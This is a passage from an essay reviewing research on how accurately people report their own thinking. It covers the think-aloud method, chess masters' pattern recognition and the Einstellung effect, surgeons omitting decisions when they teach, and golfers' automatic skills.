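Researchers can work out the plausible routes to an answer and check the fragments against them. Eccles and Arsal do this for 18 plus 16 in *The Think Aloud Method*. Someone who mutters "20", "14" and "34" has probably added the tens and the units separately, since the other obvious route goes through 24. In the multiplication, a person who worked out 25 times 36 and then took away 36 would probably have said "nine hundred", so the woman's fragments count against that route. But her report, though accurate and orderly, doesn't reveal something as basic as which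 number she split into tens and units. Multiplying 36 by 4 and then by 20 produces the same carried 2, 14, 144 and 720 as multiplying 24 by 6 and then by 30.

The experimenter could ask her, but how far we can trust her answer depends on the wording of the question. She could say yes to "Did you split the 36?" without remembering anything. "Did you split one of the numbers, and if so, which?" is a better question because she has to supply the detail herself. Ericsson and Simon consider an unprompted mention the strongest evidence.

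### Does thinking aloud alter performance?

What people say while thinking aloud is a poor guide to their ordinary thinking if speaking changes how they think. In a 1973 experiment by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while they learned which features distinguished the correct letter in each pair, and another 20 worked silently. The two groups did equally well, but the people who spoke took about 50% longer.

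A 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best statistically combined the results of 94 studies. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reports that the meta-analysis found no change in performance when people simply voiced their thoughts, but an improvement when they had to provide more, such as explanations. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts this, though Ericsson also co-wrote the meta-analysis.

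Thinking aloud can help on some tasks and hurt on others, so an average across tasks can show no effect. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the students chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three three-digit numbers in their heads. Across all four tasks, the average difference was not statistically significant. Only six students did each task under each condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

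Ericsson and Simon had warned that speaking might disrupt tasks that strain short-term memory, such as the addition, but their theory gave no reason to expect a change with the gambles. Russo and colleagues suggest that students may have calculated more carefully because somebody would hear their mistakes. Speaking had no significant effect on Raven's matrices, a visual puzzle that had seemed more likely to be affected because people must translate shapes into words. But Double and Birney describe another experiment in which older adults who thought aloud on Raven's matrices gained an average of 11 IQ points, while younger adults showed no such benefit.

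Thinking aloud is probably harmless for most tasks, but researchers can't yet use the theory to predict reliably which are exceptions. Russo and colleagues therefore recommend including a silent group for comparison.

### What the reports leave out

Even when speaking doesn't disturb the task, people don't voice all their thoughts. Ericsson and Simon note that people have nothing to report when they recognize something quickly, and that they tend to fall silent when the task becomes demanding, often when researchers most want to hear from them. A thought that leads straight to the next action may also disappear before they can voice it, as seems to happen when chess grandmasters consider their moves. The psychologist Karl Duncker observed that a record of someone thinking aloud is fairly reliable evidence of the thoughts it contains, but can't reliably show which thoughts didn't occur.

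The same limits apply to doctors. In *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, doctors thought aloud over the telephone while making diagnoses. The paper acknowledges that their reports may have missed automatic thoughts, and that they may have adjusted what they said because a researcher was listening.

Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, believes that thinking aloud misses far more than this. He trained people to describe what they were experiencing when a beeper sounded. Some took as long as 30 minutes to describe one second, and they often reported experiencing images and words at the same time, which nobody could convey by speaking one word after another. But according to Ericsson and Simon's theory, a half-hour description of one second must rely heavily on memory and inference, so describing the experience may have added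 some of the detail.

Reports given afterwards also have gaps. In a study by Russo and colleagues, students who looked back with only their answers in front of them made 25% to 74% fewer statements, depending on the task, than students who spoke while working. Showing them the original problem again helped, but in the addition task they then made about a third more statements than the students who had thought aloud. We can't tell from the counts alone whether they were redoing the sum or recalling real steps that the others hadn't had time to mention.

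To show that a report is complete, a researcher needs another record of the same thinking, and for most tasks no record is detailed enough. A report that fits a person's behaviour may still leave something out. In a card-sorting experiment that Schwartz published in 1966, the reasons people gave matched their placement of the card in all but two of 1,962 trials. Those reasons were enough to account for the choices, but other thoughts could also have contributed.

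Another experiment tested more directly how complete such reports are. People learned to sort items by a rule, wrote the rule down, and sorted a test set. A week later, they sorted the set again from their own notes. Their second sorting matched those of strangers who used the same notes more closely than it matched their own first sorting. Ericsson and Simon accept this as evidence that people had known more than they wrote down, though all the sortings were fairly similar. They add that asking people to write a rule may have been too narrow an instruction to capture everything they knew.

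Researchers can now analyse far more think-aloud recordings. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) used language models to code nearly 5,000 recordings of people playing the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle in which players combine numbers to make 24. Larger samples can reveal patterns in what people say, but not the steps they leave unspoken.

### How far the two sides disagree

Ericsson and Simon disagreed with Nisbett and Wilson less than it first appears. They pointed out that, according to the short-term memory theory, people can report the things Nisbett and Wilson thought people do know, such as what they are attending to and the intermediate results of their thinking. They objected to the questions used in the sceptical experiments, which often came too late or gave people enough background to answer without remembering anything. Some asked how people would have reacted in different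 circumstances, which they could only guess.

Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged, in a passage that Hurlburt quotes, that people might do better if researchers interrupted them in the middle of a thought and coached them to observe it, but they called such procedures "ecologically meaningless".

Both sides can also explain the results of Maier's two-cord puzzle. Ericsson and Simon point out that people who said the solution came in a single step didn't remember the swinging cord, while everyone who described more than one step mentioned it. People who could retrace their thinking may have remembered what prompted it, and the rest had to guess. But Ericsson and Simon admit they can only speculate about what people were attending to in most of the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, because nobody had collected the reports that would show it.

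Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon about why some reports are accurate. Nisbett and Wilson credit people's general theories about what causes what. That works for many explanations given afterwards, but Ericsson and Simon have the better argument about concurrent reports. If somebody mutters "one forty four" while multiplying, a general theory of how people multiply would not tell her that she had just reached 144.

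However, a concurrent report records a person's thoughts, and she can have a thought that makes no difference to her choice. This matters little in arithmetic, where a wrong intermediate result usually leads to a wrong answer, but a great deal in diagnosis. If the radiologist who left the referral note out of her explanation had been thinking aloud, she might have read out "fever, cough" before remarking on the overinflated lungs and thick bronchial walls. Her colleague would then have known that she had taken in the note, but somebody would still have had to change the note to find out whether it had affected her diagnosis.

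## Chess: what masters see and what they say they are doing

Chess researchers can do both things the radiologist's case called for: record a skilled player's thoughts while she chooses a move, then shift one piece and see whether her choice changes. They also know how skilled she is, because competitive players have Elo ratings based on their tournament results. These ratings average 1500, with a standard deviation of 200. Candidate Masters have ratings of at least 2000, Masters 2200, International Masters 2400 and Grandmasters 2500.

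### De Groot's search for what makes a master

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published the founding study in 1946. He showed a position to ordinary competitive players and to some of the world's best grandmasters, and had them think aloud until they had chosen a move. As Chase and Simon recount in *Perception in Chess* (1973), he found no large differences in how many moves the players considered or how far ahead they looked. Masters examined about as many possibilities as weaker players, or slightly fewer, but they examined good moves, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones.

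Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four levels, using one of de Groot's own positions. He transcribed what they said and charted every move they mentioned. The top three groups averaged 57 or 58 positions each and the weakest group 34, but the differences were not statistically reliable. Masters did look further ahead, with lines averaging 5.0 plies (single moves by either side) against 2.9 for the weakest group. They also considered fewer first moves, 3.2 on average against 6.5 for players rated between 1800 and 2000. Masters spent about a minute familiarizing themselves with the position before they began calculating, while the weakest group spent more than four minutes.

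These counts leave out any move that a player rejected too quickly to mention. Still, masters seem to gain a lot by considering better moves from the start, and the transcripts don't show how they find those moves.

In another experiment, de Groot let players look at a position for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. Grandmasters and masters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly, and players below master level did much worse. When the same number of pieces stood on random squares, masters did no better than anyone else, so they did not simply have better memories.

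### Finding the chunks

Chase and Simon suspected that masters remember groups of pieces rather than single ones. With four or five pieces in each group, a player could remember more than 20 pieces while holding only five groups in short-term memory. To test this, they needed to know where one group ended and the next began. They did not think players could tell them, because players take in the board so fast that the process is "probably unavailable to conscious introspection".

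"Perception in Chess" (Chase and Simon, 1973) studied three players: a master, a strong club player rated between 1800 and 2000, and a beginner. In one task, the player copied a position that stood beside an empty board, glancing at it as often as he liked. In the other, he saw the position for five seconds and rebuilt it from memory. A video recording showed when he placed each piece.

On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly after one look, the club player eight and the beginner four. All three did better on a second set of positions, chosen to avoid moments in the middle of an exchange of pieces, scoring 81%, 49% and 33%. On random boards, skill made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner did on real positions. Later experiments with more players found that experts had a very small advantage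 even on random boards. *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* (Reingold and Sheridan, 2023) suggests that familiar patterns sometimes appear on these boards by chance.

Chase and Simon used the pauses between pieces to identify the groups. When players copied a position, the pieces they set down after a single glance tended to defend each other, stand on neighbouring squares, or be of the same colour and type. Players seldom took more than two seconds between these pieces. When they worked from memory, pieces placed within two seconds of each other had the same kinds of relation, while pieces separated by a longer pause were related little more often than chance. Chase and Simon therefore treated each quick run of pieces as a chunk. Of the master's 77 chunks, 60 belonged to three familiar types: chains of pawns, the usual defensive formation around a castled king,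 and clusters of pieces of one colour.

The study had only one player at each level, so it cannot show how much masters differ from one another. The master recognised four of the positions in the second set within a second of seeing them. He scored 83% on those and 79% on the others, so recognising the game seems to have made almost no difference. Yet if someone had asked why he remembered those four so well, he could have replied, sincerely and plausibly, that he knew the games.

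The master also paused longer and made more mistakes at the end of each attempt. Chase and Simon thought he was often working out where the remaining pieces should be rather than remembering where he had seen them. De Groot had calculated that simply setting up a typical master position would place more than 44% of the pieces correctly. Even a simple memory test therefore mixes what a player saw with what he knows about chess, and someone looking at the finished board could not easily tell the two apart.

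### How a pattern suggests a move

Chase and Simon proposed that the chunks players use to remember positions also suggest moves. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) explains how. Each chunk in long-term memory acts as the first half of a rule, "if this pattern is present, consider this move". A player may notice an isolated pawn, which has no friendly pawn beside it to protect it, and think of putting a knight on the square in front of the pawn. She then imagines the knight there, and new patterns in the imagined position suggest replies. She continues in this way, with recognition suggesting moves at each step, until she can judge the result.

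Early estimates were that a master knows 10,000 to 100,000 chunks, and Reingold and Sheridan cite a more recent estimate of about 300,000. Nobody could recite that many, and most of them probably have no name.

In the 1980s and 1990s, the psychologist Dennis Holding argued that the theory's chunks were too small to explain the broad understanding masters display, and that experts store positions in long-term memory much faster than the theory allowed. Gobet and Simon accept both points. In Chase and Simon's experiment, players could pick up only as many pieces as fit in one hand, which kept the chunks artificially small. When players rebuilt positions on a computer, masters and grandmasters produced chunks averaging up to 17 pieces. In Gobet and Simon's revision, template theory, patterns that a player often sees grow into larger structures with a fixed core and open slots. A template for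 a common opening might fix the pawns and leave slots for the pieces that vary from game to game, so an expert can fill in the details in a fraction of a second.

Gobet and Simon reject Holding's other main complaint, that the theory ignores calculation, because Chase and Simon had described how recognition and calculation work together. Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, which explains how fire commanders decide, also combines the two.

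Recognition also appears hard to switch off. Reingold and Sheridan describe an experiment in which players saw a small board with a king and two possible attackers, and had to say whether one marked attacker was giving check. Novices benefited from knowing which piece to examine, but experts did not. Experts also had trouble when the marked piece was not giving check and the other piece was. They had evidently processed the piece they were supposed to ignore.

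In their own experiment, Reingold and Sheridan timed players who were searching for a board on which two pieces attacked the king at once. Experts were much faster than novices when the boards used ordinary chess symbols, but they lost much of this advantage when letters replaced the symbols. The letters carried the same information, so expert perception must depend partly on how the pieces look. An expert explaining how she spotted an attack would talk about the bishop's diagonal and would be unlikely to mention the shape of its symbol.

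### What a master can tell us

A master who thinks aloud can report which moves she considered and in what order, the replies she expected, and her verdict on the final position. Such reports are good evidence under Ericsson and Simon's theory, and Gobet's results give some further support. The depth of the lines his players described accounted for about 19% of the variation in the quality of the moves they chose. This doesn't prove that deeper calculation caused the better choices, since stronger players may simply calculate more deeply and also choose better moves, but it would be surprising if the reported lines had nothing to do with the thinking.

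Explaining why a move came to mind is harder. Suppose a master first considers moving her knight to the square in front of an isolated pawn, and says she thought of the move because the pawn is isolated. If template theory is right, the pawn may well have prompted the idea. But chess books commonly recommend putting a knight there, so she could have given the same reason without knowing what prompted her. To test her explanation, a researcher would have to change the position so that the pawn is no longer isolated, keep everything else as similar as possible, and see whether she still thought of the move.

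The reason a master gives for a move is most likely to be correct when the pattern is well known and has a name, because she learned the pattern and the move together. Nisbett and Wilson gave a similar explanation for why clinicians who follow explicit rules can describe what they do. She has no such help with the tens of thousands of unnamed patterns. Some grandmasters don't try to explain their moves. Vincent Keymer told a German newspaper in 2023 that when he sees a familiar kind of position, "my feeling tells me what to do". He attributed this to his long experience with the structures and plans in such positions, which is a sensible general theory about intuition but doesn't identify what prompted any one move.

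In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) tested how well players judge a position before they have time to calculate. They showed 63 players 56 positions for five seconds each and asked who stood better and by how much. The players ranged from Candidate Masters to some of the best in the world, including one rated above 2800. Skill accounted for 44% of the variation in their errors, measured against a strong chess program. Players judged positions with fewer pieces more accurately, as Chassy and colleagues had expected if players build up a judgement from chunks. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart hold instead that experts grasp a situation whole and never identify its parts. Chassy and colleagues take this to mean that the number of pieces should not matter. An evaluation can therefore depend on many small acts of recognition even if the player experiences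 it as a single impression.

Nobody asked the players for their reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that they are unaware of how they reach these judgements. Gobet and Chassy had earlier listed lack of awareness as one of five defining features of expert intuition, so in their work it is an assumption.

### How often calculation changes the choice

The value of a master's report depends on how much her calculation influenced the move. The lines she reports are among the causes of the move if she would have played something else without calculating, but they are only a justification if she had already chosen her first idea and calculated just to reassure herself.

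In a 2012 study by Moxley and colleagues, players thought about positions for up to five minutes. Stronger players named better first moves, but in complex positions players of all levels improved on the first move they mentioned. The quality of that first move accounted for 7.8% of the variation in skill, and the quality of the final choice for 15.2%. Chassy and colleagues object that players usually study a position for a minute or more before they propose anything, so the first move they name already reflects some thinking. If so, the study could have understated how much thinking improves on a first impression.

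To capture players' first ideas earlier, Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, gave 34 players 15 seconds to write down a move, another 45 seconds to list other moves worth considering, and then four minutes to make a final choice. Players rated below 2400 chose better moves when they had more time. The ten strongest, all International Masters or Grandmasters, did not, and the first moves they listed were better than their second and third. This suggests that the very best players calculate mainly to confirm what they already see. However, the difference between strong and weak players in how much they gained from extra time was not statistically significant, and the study used only four positions. The strongest players' average move quality also doesn't show whether they kept their first moves, since some may have switched to others that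 were just as good.

*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) used the same four positions with 92 players, most of them weaker. The players' first ideas were not reliably better than their later ones, and they kept the first idea as their final choice only 37.3% of the time. Raab and colleagues conclude that quick choices were no worse than considered ones, but this is hard to reconcile with their averages. Expert ratings averaged 2.32 for moves entered under time pressure and 2.93 for moves entered without it.

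Records of real games don't settle the matter because players choose when to stop and think. Russek (2025) found that they think longer when calculating is likely to help. Neuroscience News reported in 2026 that professionals' faster moves were better than their slower ones, even in positions of equal objective difficulty, but the players may have slowed down because they were already in trouble. A 1988 experiment described by Chassy and colleagues is a better guide because it controlled the clock. Masters played about as well at five seconds a move as at two minutes, while players rated between 1600 and 1800 played worse at the faster pace.

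How much players search also depends on the kind of position. Campitelli and Gobet gave players deliberately complex positions and found that stronger players searched much further and faster, with strong masters sometimes examining ten times as much as players in earlier studies. De Groot's finding that masters search no more than others may partly reflect the positions he used. However, his overall conclusions held up when Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated his think-aloud experiment with 22 players in *Expertise in complex decision making*, although Grandmasters and International Masters searched faster than weaker players.

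Calculation probably changes most players' choice of move often, but less often for the very best players in positions they can read at a glance. The lines a master reports therefore help explain the choice in many cases. They are least informative in familiar positions, where masters tend to play the first move they think of.

### When the familiar move hides a better one

A player's first idea can also affect what they find afterwards. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. After solving five puzzles by one method, more than 80% of people missed a shorter method on puzzles where either would work. When only the shorter method worked, 64% failed to solve the puzzle, compared with 5% of people who had not done the first five.

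Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, looked for the same effect in 34 strong chess players, who needed no training puzzles because they had spent years learning familiar patterns. The researchers showed them a position in which White could force checkmate in five moves by a well-known sequence called a smothered mate, or in three moves by a less familiar route. In this smothered mate, White gives up the queen to draw an enemy rook onto the king's last escape square, and a knight then mates the king, which is trapped by its own pieces. The researchers asked the players to find the shortest win while thinking aloud, with no time limit.

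Players who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one black bishop moved to a square where it prevented the smothered mate. The three-move mate still worked. The researchers also showed both solutions to 12 other experts and asked them to predict how many players at each level would find the shorter one.

| Players | Found the three-move mate when the familiar mate was available | Other experts' prediction | Found it when the familiar mate was not available |
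|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 100% | Not reported | Not tested |
| International Masters (6) | 50% | 86% | 100% |
| Masters (11) | 18% | 74% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters (11) | 0% | 59% | 100% |

The players were capable of finding the shorter mate, but the familiar one had kept them from it. To measure this effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave weaker players the version without the smothered mate. Of those rated between 1800 and 2000, 63% solved it, slightly more than the share of International Masters who found the short mate in the original version. Across the three levels that showed the effect, the familiar mate made strong players perform about as well as players three standard deviations below them, a gap so wide that the weaker player would almost never win a game. The effect was similar in size in other positions, where the players had to find the best move rather than the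 quickest mate.

The groups were small, so half of the International Masters was only three people. A curve fitted to all the results gives a typical Grandmaster about a 64% chance of finding the short mate, so the Grandmasters' six out of six may have been partly luck. The general pattern of stronger players resisting the effect better is more secure than the individual percentages.

The other experts' predictions were far too optimistic. One said that no Master would miss the shorter solution. The experts had just seen both solutions, and a solution often looks obvious once you know it. Even so, they were strong players predicting how other strong players would do, and they greatly underestimated how much a familiar idea would interfere.

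In the think-aloud records, every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Grandmasters found the three-move mate after a median of seven more seconds. The Masters and Candidate Masters who missed it gave up after a median of eight, although they had no time limit. Bilalić and colleagues point out that players who succeeded had searched no longer than players who failed, so greater persistence cannot explain the difference. But stopping early may still have mattered, because when the smothered mate was unavailable, Masters took 44 seconds on average to find the shorter mate, and Candidate Masters took 120. Eight seconds would probably not have been enough for many of them, wherever they had looked.

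### Watching where the players looked

In a further experiment, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, tracked the eyes of two new groups of Candidate Masters. The first group saw the version with both mates, and none of them found the shorter one. The second group saw the version without the smothered mate, and all of them found it. Players in the first group reported that they were looking for a shorter mate after they had spotted the familiar smothered mate, but their eyes kept returning to the squares of the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter one. Players in the second group at first looked equally at relevant and irrelevant squares, then concentrated on the key squares shortly before they announced the answer.

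The familiar idea kept interfering even after it stopped working. Bilalić and colleagues compared players who had struggled with the first version to similar players who had not. In the version without the smothered mate, the first group took 78 seconds to find the answer and the second group took 37, even though the first group knew the position better.

The researchers think a familiar pattern directs attention to whatever fits it. The player then notices more evidence for her first idea and less for any alternative, and feels that she has examined the position fairly. In a later Scientific American article for a general audience, *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, they write that people in this state "literally do not see" the alternatives. That claim is stronger than their evidence, because the players did look at the other squares, though they spent little time on them.

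*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) examines when the effect disappears. In the study, 17 experts and 17 novices were given four positions in which a familiar checkmate seemed possible in one corner but did not work, while the best move lay elsewhere. In one position, the tempting move in the corner was still fairly good, and eight players in each group chose it. In the other three, it was a blunder, which every expert and most novices avoided. The players who chose the fairly good move kept looking at that corner throughout, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked away.

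Players therefore seem to stay focused on a familiar idea mainly when it works well enough, since an adequate move, unlike a blunder, gives them no reason to reject it. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players with an adequate solution may also be less motivated to search, which fits the eight-second searches in the earlier experiment. However, only one of their positions had a tempting move that was fairly good, so something else about that position could explain part of the difference.

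The blunders also show how calculation can matter even when the final choice doesn't reveal it. The experts considered the familiar move and dropped it once they saw how Black could defend. They might well have played it if there had been no defence. A master who checks her first idea and keeps it may likewise have been ready to abandon it, so the check can be part of the reason for her move even when it doesn't change the move.

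### Was the players' report wrong?

The case against the players' accounts depends on inferring their thoughts from their eye movements. Chase and Simon warned that eye movements do not show which pieces a player sees at the edge of her vision. The problem is worse for experts, who can examine a square without looking directly at it. Reingold and Sheridan report that strong players take in far more of the board at each glance than novices do, and often fix their gaze between pieces rather than on them.

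A player may also look at one part of the board while thinking about another. Some of Sheridan and Reingold's experts chose a move on the far side of the board, then kept glancing back at the corner to work out how the move would affect the pieces there. Judged by total looking time alone, they would have seemed unable to let go of the familiar idea. Sheridan and Reingold recommend also counting separate visits, because these experts made many short ones.

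Another difficulty is that a player's eyes may not follow her thoughts exactly. In Bilalić and colleagues' position, both mates begin with the same queen move and diverge only at White's second move. To find the shorter one, a player has to notice a possibility in a position she is imagining, while the pieces in front of her stay where they are. Still, the players who succeeded turned their gaze to the key squares just before they answered, so in this position gaze was a reasonable guide to whether someone was close to the solution. The eye movements also agree with the results, since none of the players whose gaze stayed with the smothered mate found anything else.

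The players said they were looking for a shorter mate, and that was probably true. It described a goal they had in mind at that moment, and they did keep searching after they had a solution. Listeners would naturally take it to mean that the players were searching the board broadly, which was apparently false, but the players may not have meant to claim that. As far as the published accounts show, nobody asked them which squares they had examined or how thoroughly, so we don't know whether they held a false belief about their search or just failed to describe it.

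Players can describe other parts of the process accurately. Most of Sheridan and Reingold's players said afterwards that they had considered the familiar move first, and their eye movements were consistent with this. On average, experts first looked at the relevant corner after 407 milliseconds and novices after 719. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the interviewers had shown the players a diagram with that corner outlined and asked what they had thought about it. One expert who found the best move said he had seen no mate in the corner, "so I looked at the other side of the board". His account also fits the eye movements of the players who chose the same move.

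The most serious omission is the effect of the players' first idea. The Candidate Masters knew they had seen the smothered mate, and they said so. If a colleague had asked why they settled on it, they could truthfully have answered that they had looked for a shorter mate and found none. That answer leaves out how seeing the smothered mate kept them from finding the shorter one, which the same kind of player found every time when the smothered mate was unavailable. General knowledge of chess players would not have revealed this cause either. The 12 experts who made predictions knew the familiar mate was there, and they still expected most Candidate Masters to find the shorter one.

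## What experts leave out once a skill is automatic

Most of a chess master's patterns have no names, and she never learned them as rules, but many other experts did begin with rules. A surgical trainee, for example, is told where to put her hands and what to check before each cut, and can repeat these instructions. Years later she operates faster and better, but when she teaches her own trainees, her explanations may leave out things they need to know.

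### How practice removes the steps

Ivy (2023), in *Unconscious Intelligence in the Skilled Control of Expert Action*, traces the standard explanation to the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner, who argued in 1967 that people need to think less about a skill as they get better at it. John Anderson turned this idea into a detailed theory in 1982. In his theory, a beginner's knowledge is declarative, meaning it consists of facts she can state. To use a fact, she has to recall it and work out what to do. Practice gradually replaces the facts with procedures, which Anderson modelled as rules that link a condition directly to an action.

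An instructor teaching someone to change gear in a car tells her to ease off the accelerator, press the clutch, move the lever and release the clutch. At first she recalls each instruction before following it. With practice, the sound of the engine triggers the movement and she no longer has to recall the instructions. Further practice merges actions that always follow one another into a single rule, so pressing the clutch is no longer a separate step that she might notice.

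This theory predicts that experts will leave steps out, because they no longer notice the ones that have merged. When the driver describes a gear change, she may omit the clutch without realizing it. Experts usually make up a false step only when they feel pressed to answer a question and have a general theory to draw an answer from. We should therefore expect gaps when experts list the steps of a procedure, and more false statements when somebody asks them how or why they did a particular thing. The driver may also sincerely repeat what her instructor told her, even if she now does something different.

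Theorists disagree about how much of an expert's skill becomes automatic. According to Feldon's encyclopedia entry *Expertise*, Ericsson thinks aspiring experts should resist automaticity, because a skill stops improving when they stop paying attention to it. Feldon replies that basic skills have to become automatic to free attention for harder problems. He thinks the most adaptable experts keep conscious decision points, where the details of the case determine what they do next. If he is right, experts should describe their decisions better than their routine movements, but studies of surgeons seem to show the reverse.

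### Where the 70% figure comes from

For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three colorectal surgeons with reputations as outstanding teachers while they taught junior doctors to perform a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and describe every step and decision as thoroughly as they could. Afterwards, an interviewer went through the films with the surgeons and asked probing questions, a method known as cognitive task analysis. The researchers used the answers to list 26 steps and 14 or 16 decision points (the article gives both figures), then checked what each surgeon had said while teaching against these lists.

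The surgeons mentioned 46% to 61% of the steps, but explained how to carry out only 26% to 50% of them. They mentioned 25% to 43% of the decisions.

Researchers often say that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they explain a complex task, but the measurements behind this figure cover only a few experts and specific medical procedures. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012), four trauma surgeons described from memory how to insert a temporary shunt into a damaged thigh artery, and they left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports similar results for three experts who taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut into the neck to open the airway. Yet *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge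 and skills* (Yates, Feldon and Clark, 2011) presents the figure as a general fact about experts, and *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* applies it to medical experts as a group.

Surgeons omitted much less when describing simpler tasks. In *Developing Cognitive Task Analysis–based Educational Videos for Basic Surgical Skills*, Yeung, McMillan and colleagues (2017) recorded surgeons demonstrating skills such as suturing and hand splinting.

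| Procedure | Surgeons | Decisions omitted | Other omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy (Sullivan and colleagues) | 3 | 57% to 75% | 39% to 54% of steps |
| Cricothyrotomy (*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*) | 3 | 73% on average | 51% of actions, 71% of clinical knowledge |
| Artery shunt (Clark and colleagues) | 4 | Nearly 70% | No figure |
| Basic skills (Yeung and colleagues) | 3 for each skill | No separate figure | 27% to 40% of all steps |

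The 70% figure fairly summarizes the share of decisions that at most ten surgeons left out when they described three procedures without prompting. It doesn't apply to experts in general or to everything experts know. Even for these surgeons it is imprecise, because the cricothyrotomy list had only five decisions, so each one a surgeon mentioned changed her score by 20 percentage points.

The scores also depend on what the researchers put on their lists. Sullivan and colleagues found no accepted standard for colonoscopy, so they relied on their own three surgeons, and a single analyst did the interviews. A surgeon could therefore lose marks for leaving out a step that only a colleague takes. Such differences are frequent. In the study of basic skills, all three surgeons had only 30% to 48% of the steps for each skill in common.

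Some of the omitted decisions may never have come up. For example, the colonoscopy list includes deciding whether the camera is having trouble at a sharp bend in the bowel. A surgeon whose camera passes the bend easily has no trouble to report. Sullivan and colleagues accept that a harder case might have prompted the surgeons to say more. This could explain why the surgeons described so few decisions, even if Feldon is right that experts make them consciously. Other items, such as obtaining the patient's consent and checking the equipment, have little to do with automatic skill, and a surgeon might leave them out because they seem obvious.

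In the cricothyrotomy study, experts described 44% of the listed items unprompted and 66% when an interviewer prompted them. Much of what they first left out was knowledge they could put into words but hadn't thought to mention. Sullivan and colleagues write that experts have "literally lost access" to the steps and decisions they omit, but their method suggests otherwise, because every item on the list came from something a surgeon had said in an interview. Any steps that no surgeon could describe would never have reached the list, so these studies cannot show how many there are.

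When prompted, a surgeon may also answer by inferring what she ought to consider. Such answers help trainees but are weaker evidence of what guided her during the operation.

### When experts contradict their own actions

In the 2007 conference paper *Experimental design and analysis strategies*, Feldon studied how psychologists design experiments, a skill that consists almost entirely of making decisions. Participants could clearly state their overall strategy, such as starting with a strong prediction or keeping each design as simple as possible. But they left out at least 48% of the steps they had taken to design studies and evaluate the results.

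Researchers' explanations of their own work can be false as well as incomplete. *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is* (Feldon, 2010) compared what researchers at several levels of expertise did with how they explained it, as they designed experiments in a simulation and analysed the data. Feldon concluded that the explanations were largely inaccurate. Inaccurate statements were more common when participants did more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model or assessing a situation.

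Feldon argues that these contradictions matter more than the omissions. An expert may skip a step because she assumes her students already know it, but that assumption would not lead her to describe something that conflicts with a recording of what she did. Feldon takes the contradictions as a sign that experts are partly unaware of their own actions.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because automatic skill explains only why the expert lacks the memory. She must also have drawn her account from general knowledge of how researchers work, or recited a rule she once learned. The link with abstract thinking fits this, because a methods course provides plenty of respectable things to say about hypotheses and models. But abstract thinking is also harder to score, because scorers have to infer an expert's mental model, while they can see from a recording which experiment she ran.

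### Remembering a putt

In experiments published in 2001, the psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked novice and experienced golfers how to putt in general and what they remembered of the putt they had just taken. The experienced golfers gave fuller general descriptions but remembered less of the putt itself. When recalling that putt, they reported about two fewer mechanical steps, such as positioning their hands, than novices did.

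A later experiment suggests that experienced golfers leave out the details of a routine putt because they give it little attention, not because they find it too dull to write about. In *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution*, experienced golfers putted just as accurately while listening for particular words, and afterwards they recognised more of the words than novices did, so they evidently had attention to spare. When the same golfers used an S-shaped, oddly weighted putter, which forced them to attend to what they were doing, they remembered their putts in detail, but the listening task now made them less accurate.

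Paying attention to an automatic skill can make performance worse. Beilock, Carr and colleagues found in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* that experienced golfers putted more accurately when a second task distracted them than when they had to monitor their stroke. Experienced footballers likewise dribbled better with their stronger right foot when distracted, but better with their left when they attended to the movement. Automaticity is therefore specific to a well-practised action, and one person can describe some parts of her skill much better than others.

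Describing a skill may also disturb it. In *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, Flegal and Anderson had golfers learn a putting task and then either describe their actions in detail or do an unrelated verbal task. Describing their putts made it harder for the more skilled golfers to putt as well as they had before, though even they had only intermediate skill.

Experts who know a lot about a skill but remember little of a particular performance are likely to explain that performance misleadingly. If someone asks an experienced golfer why her last putt went left, she can say a great deal about why putts go left. Her answer will sound more expert than a novice's but may contain less information about that putt.

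### Skills that never had a rule

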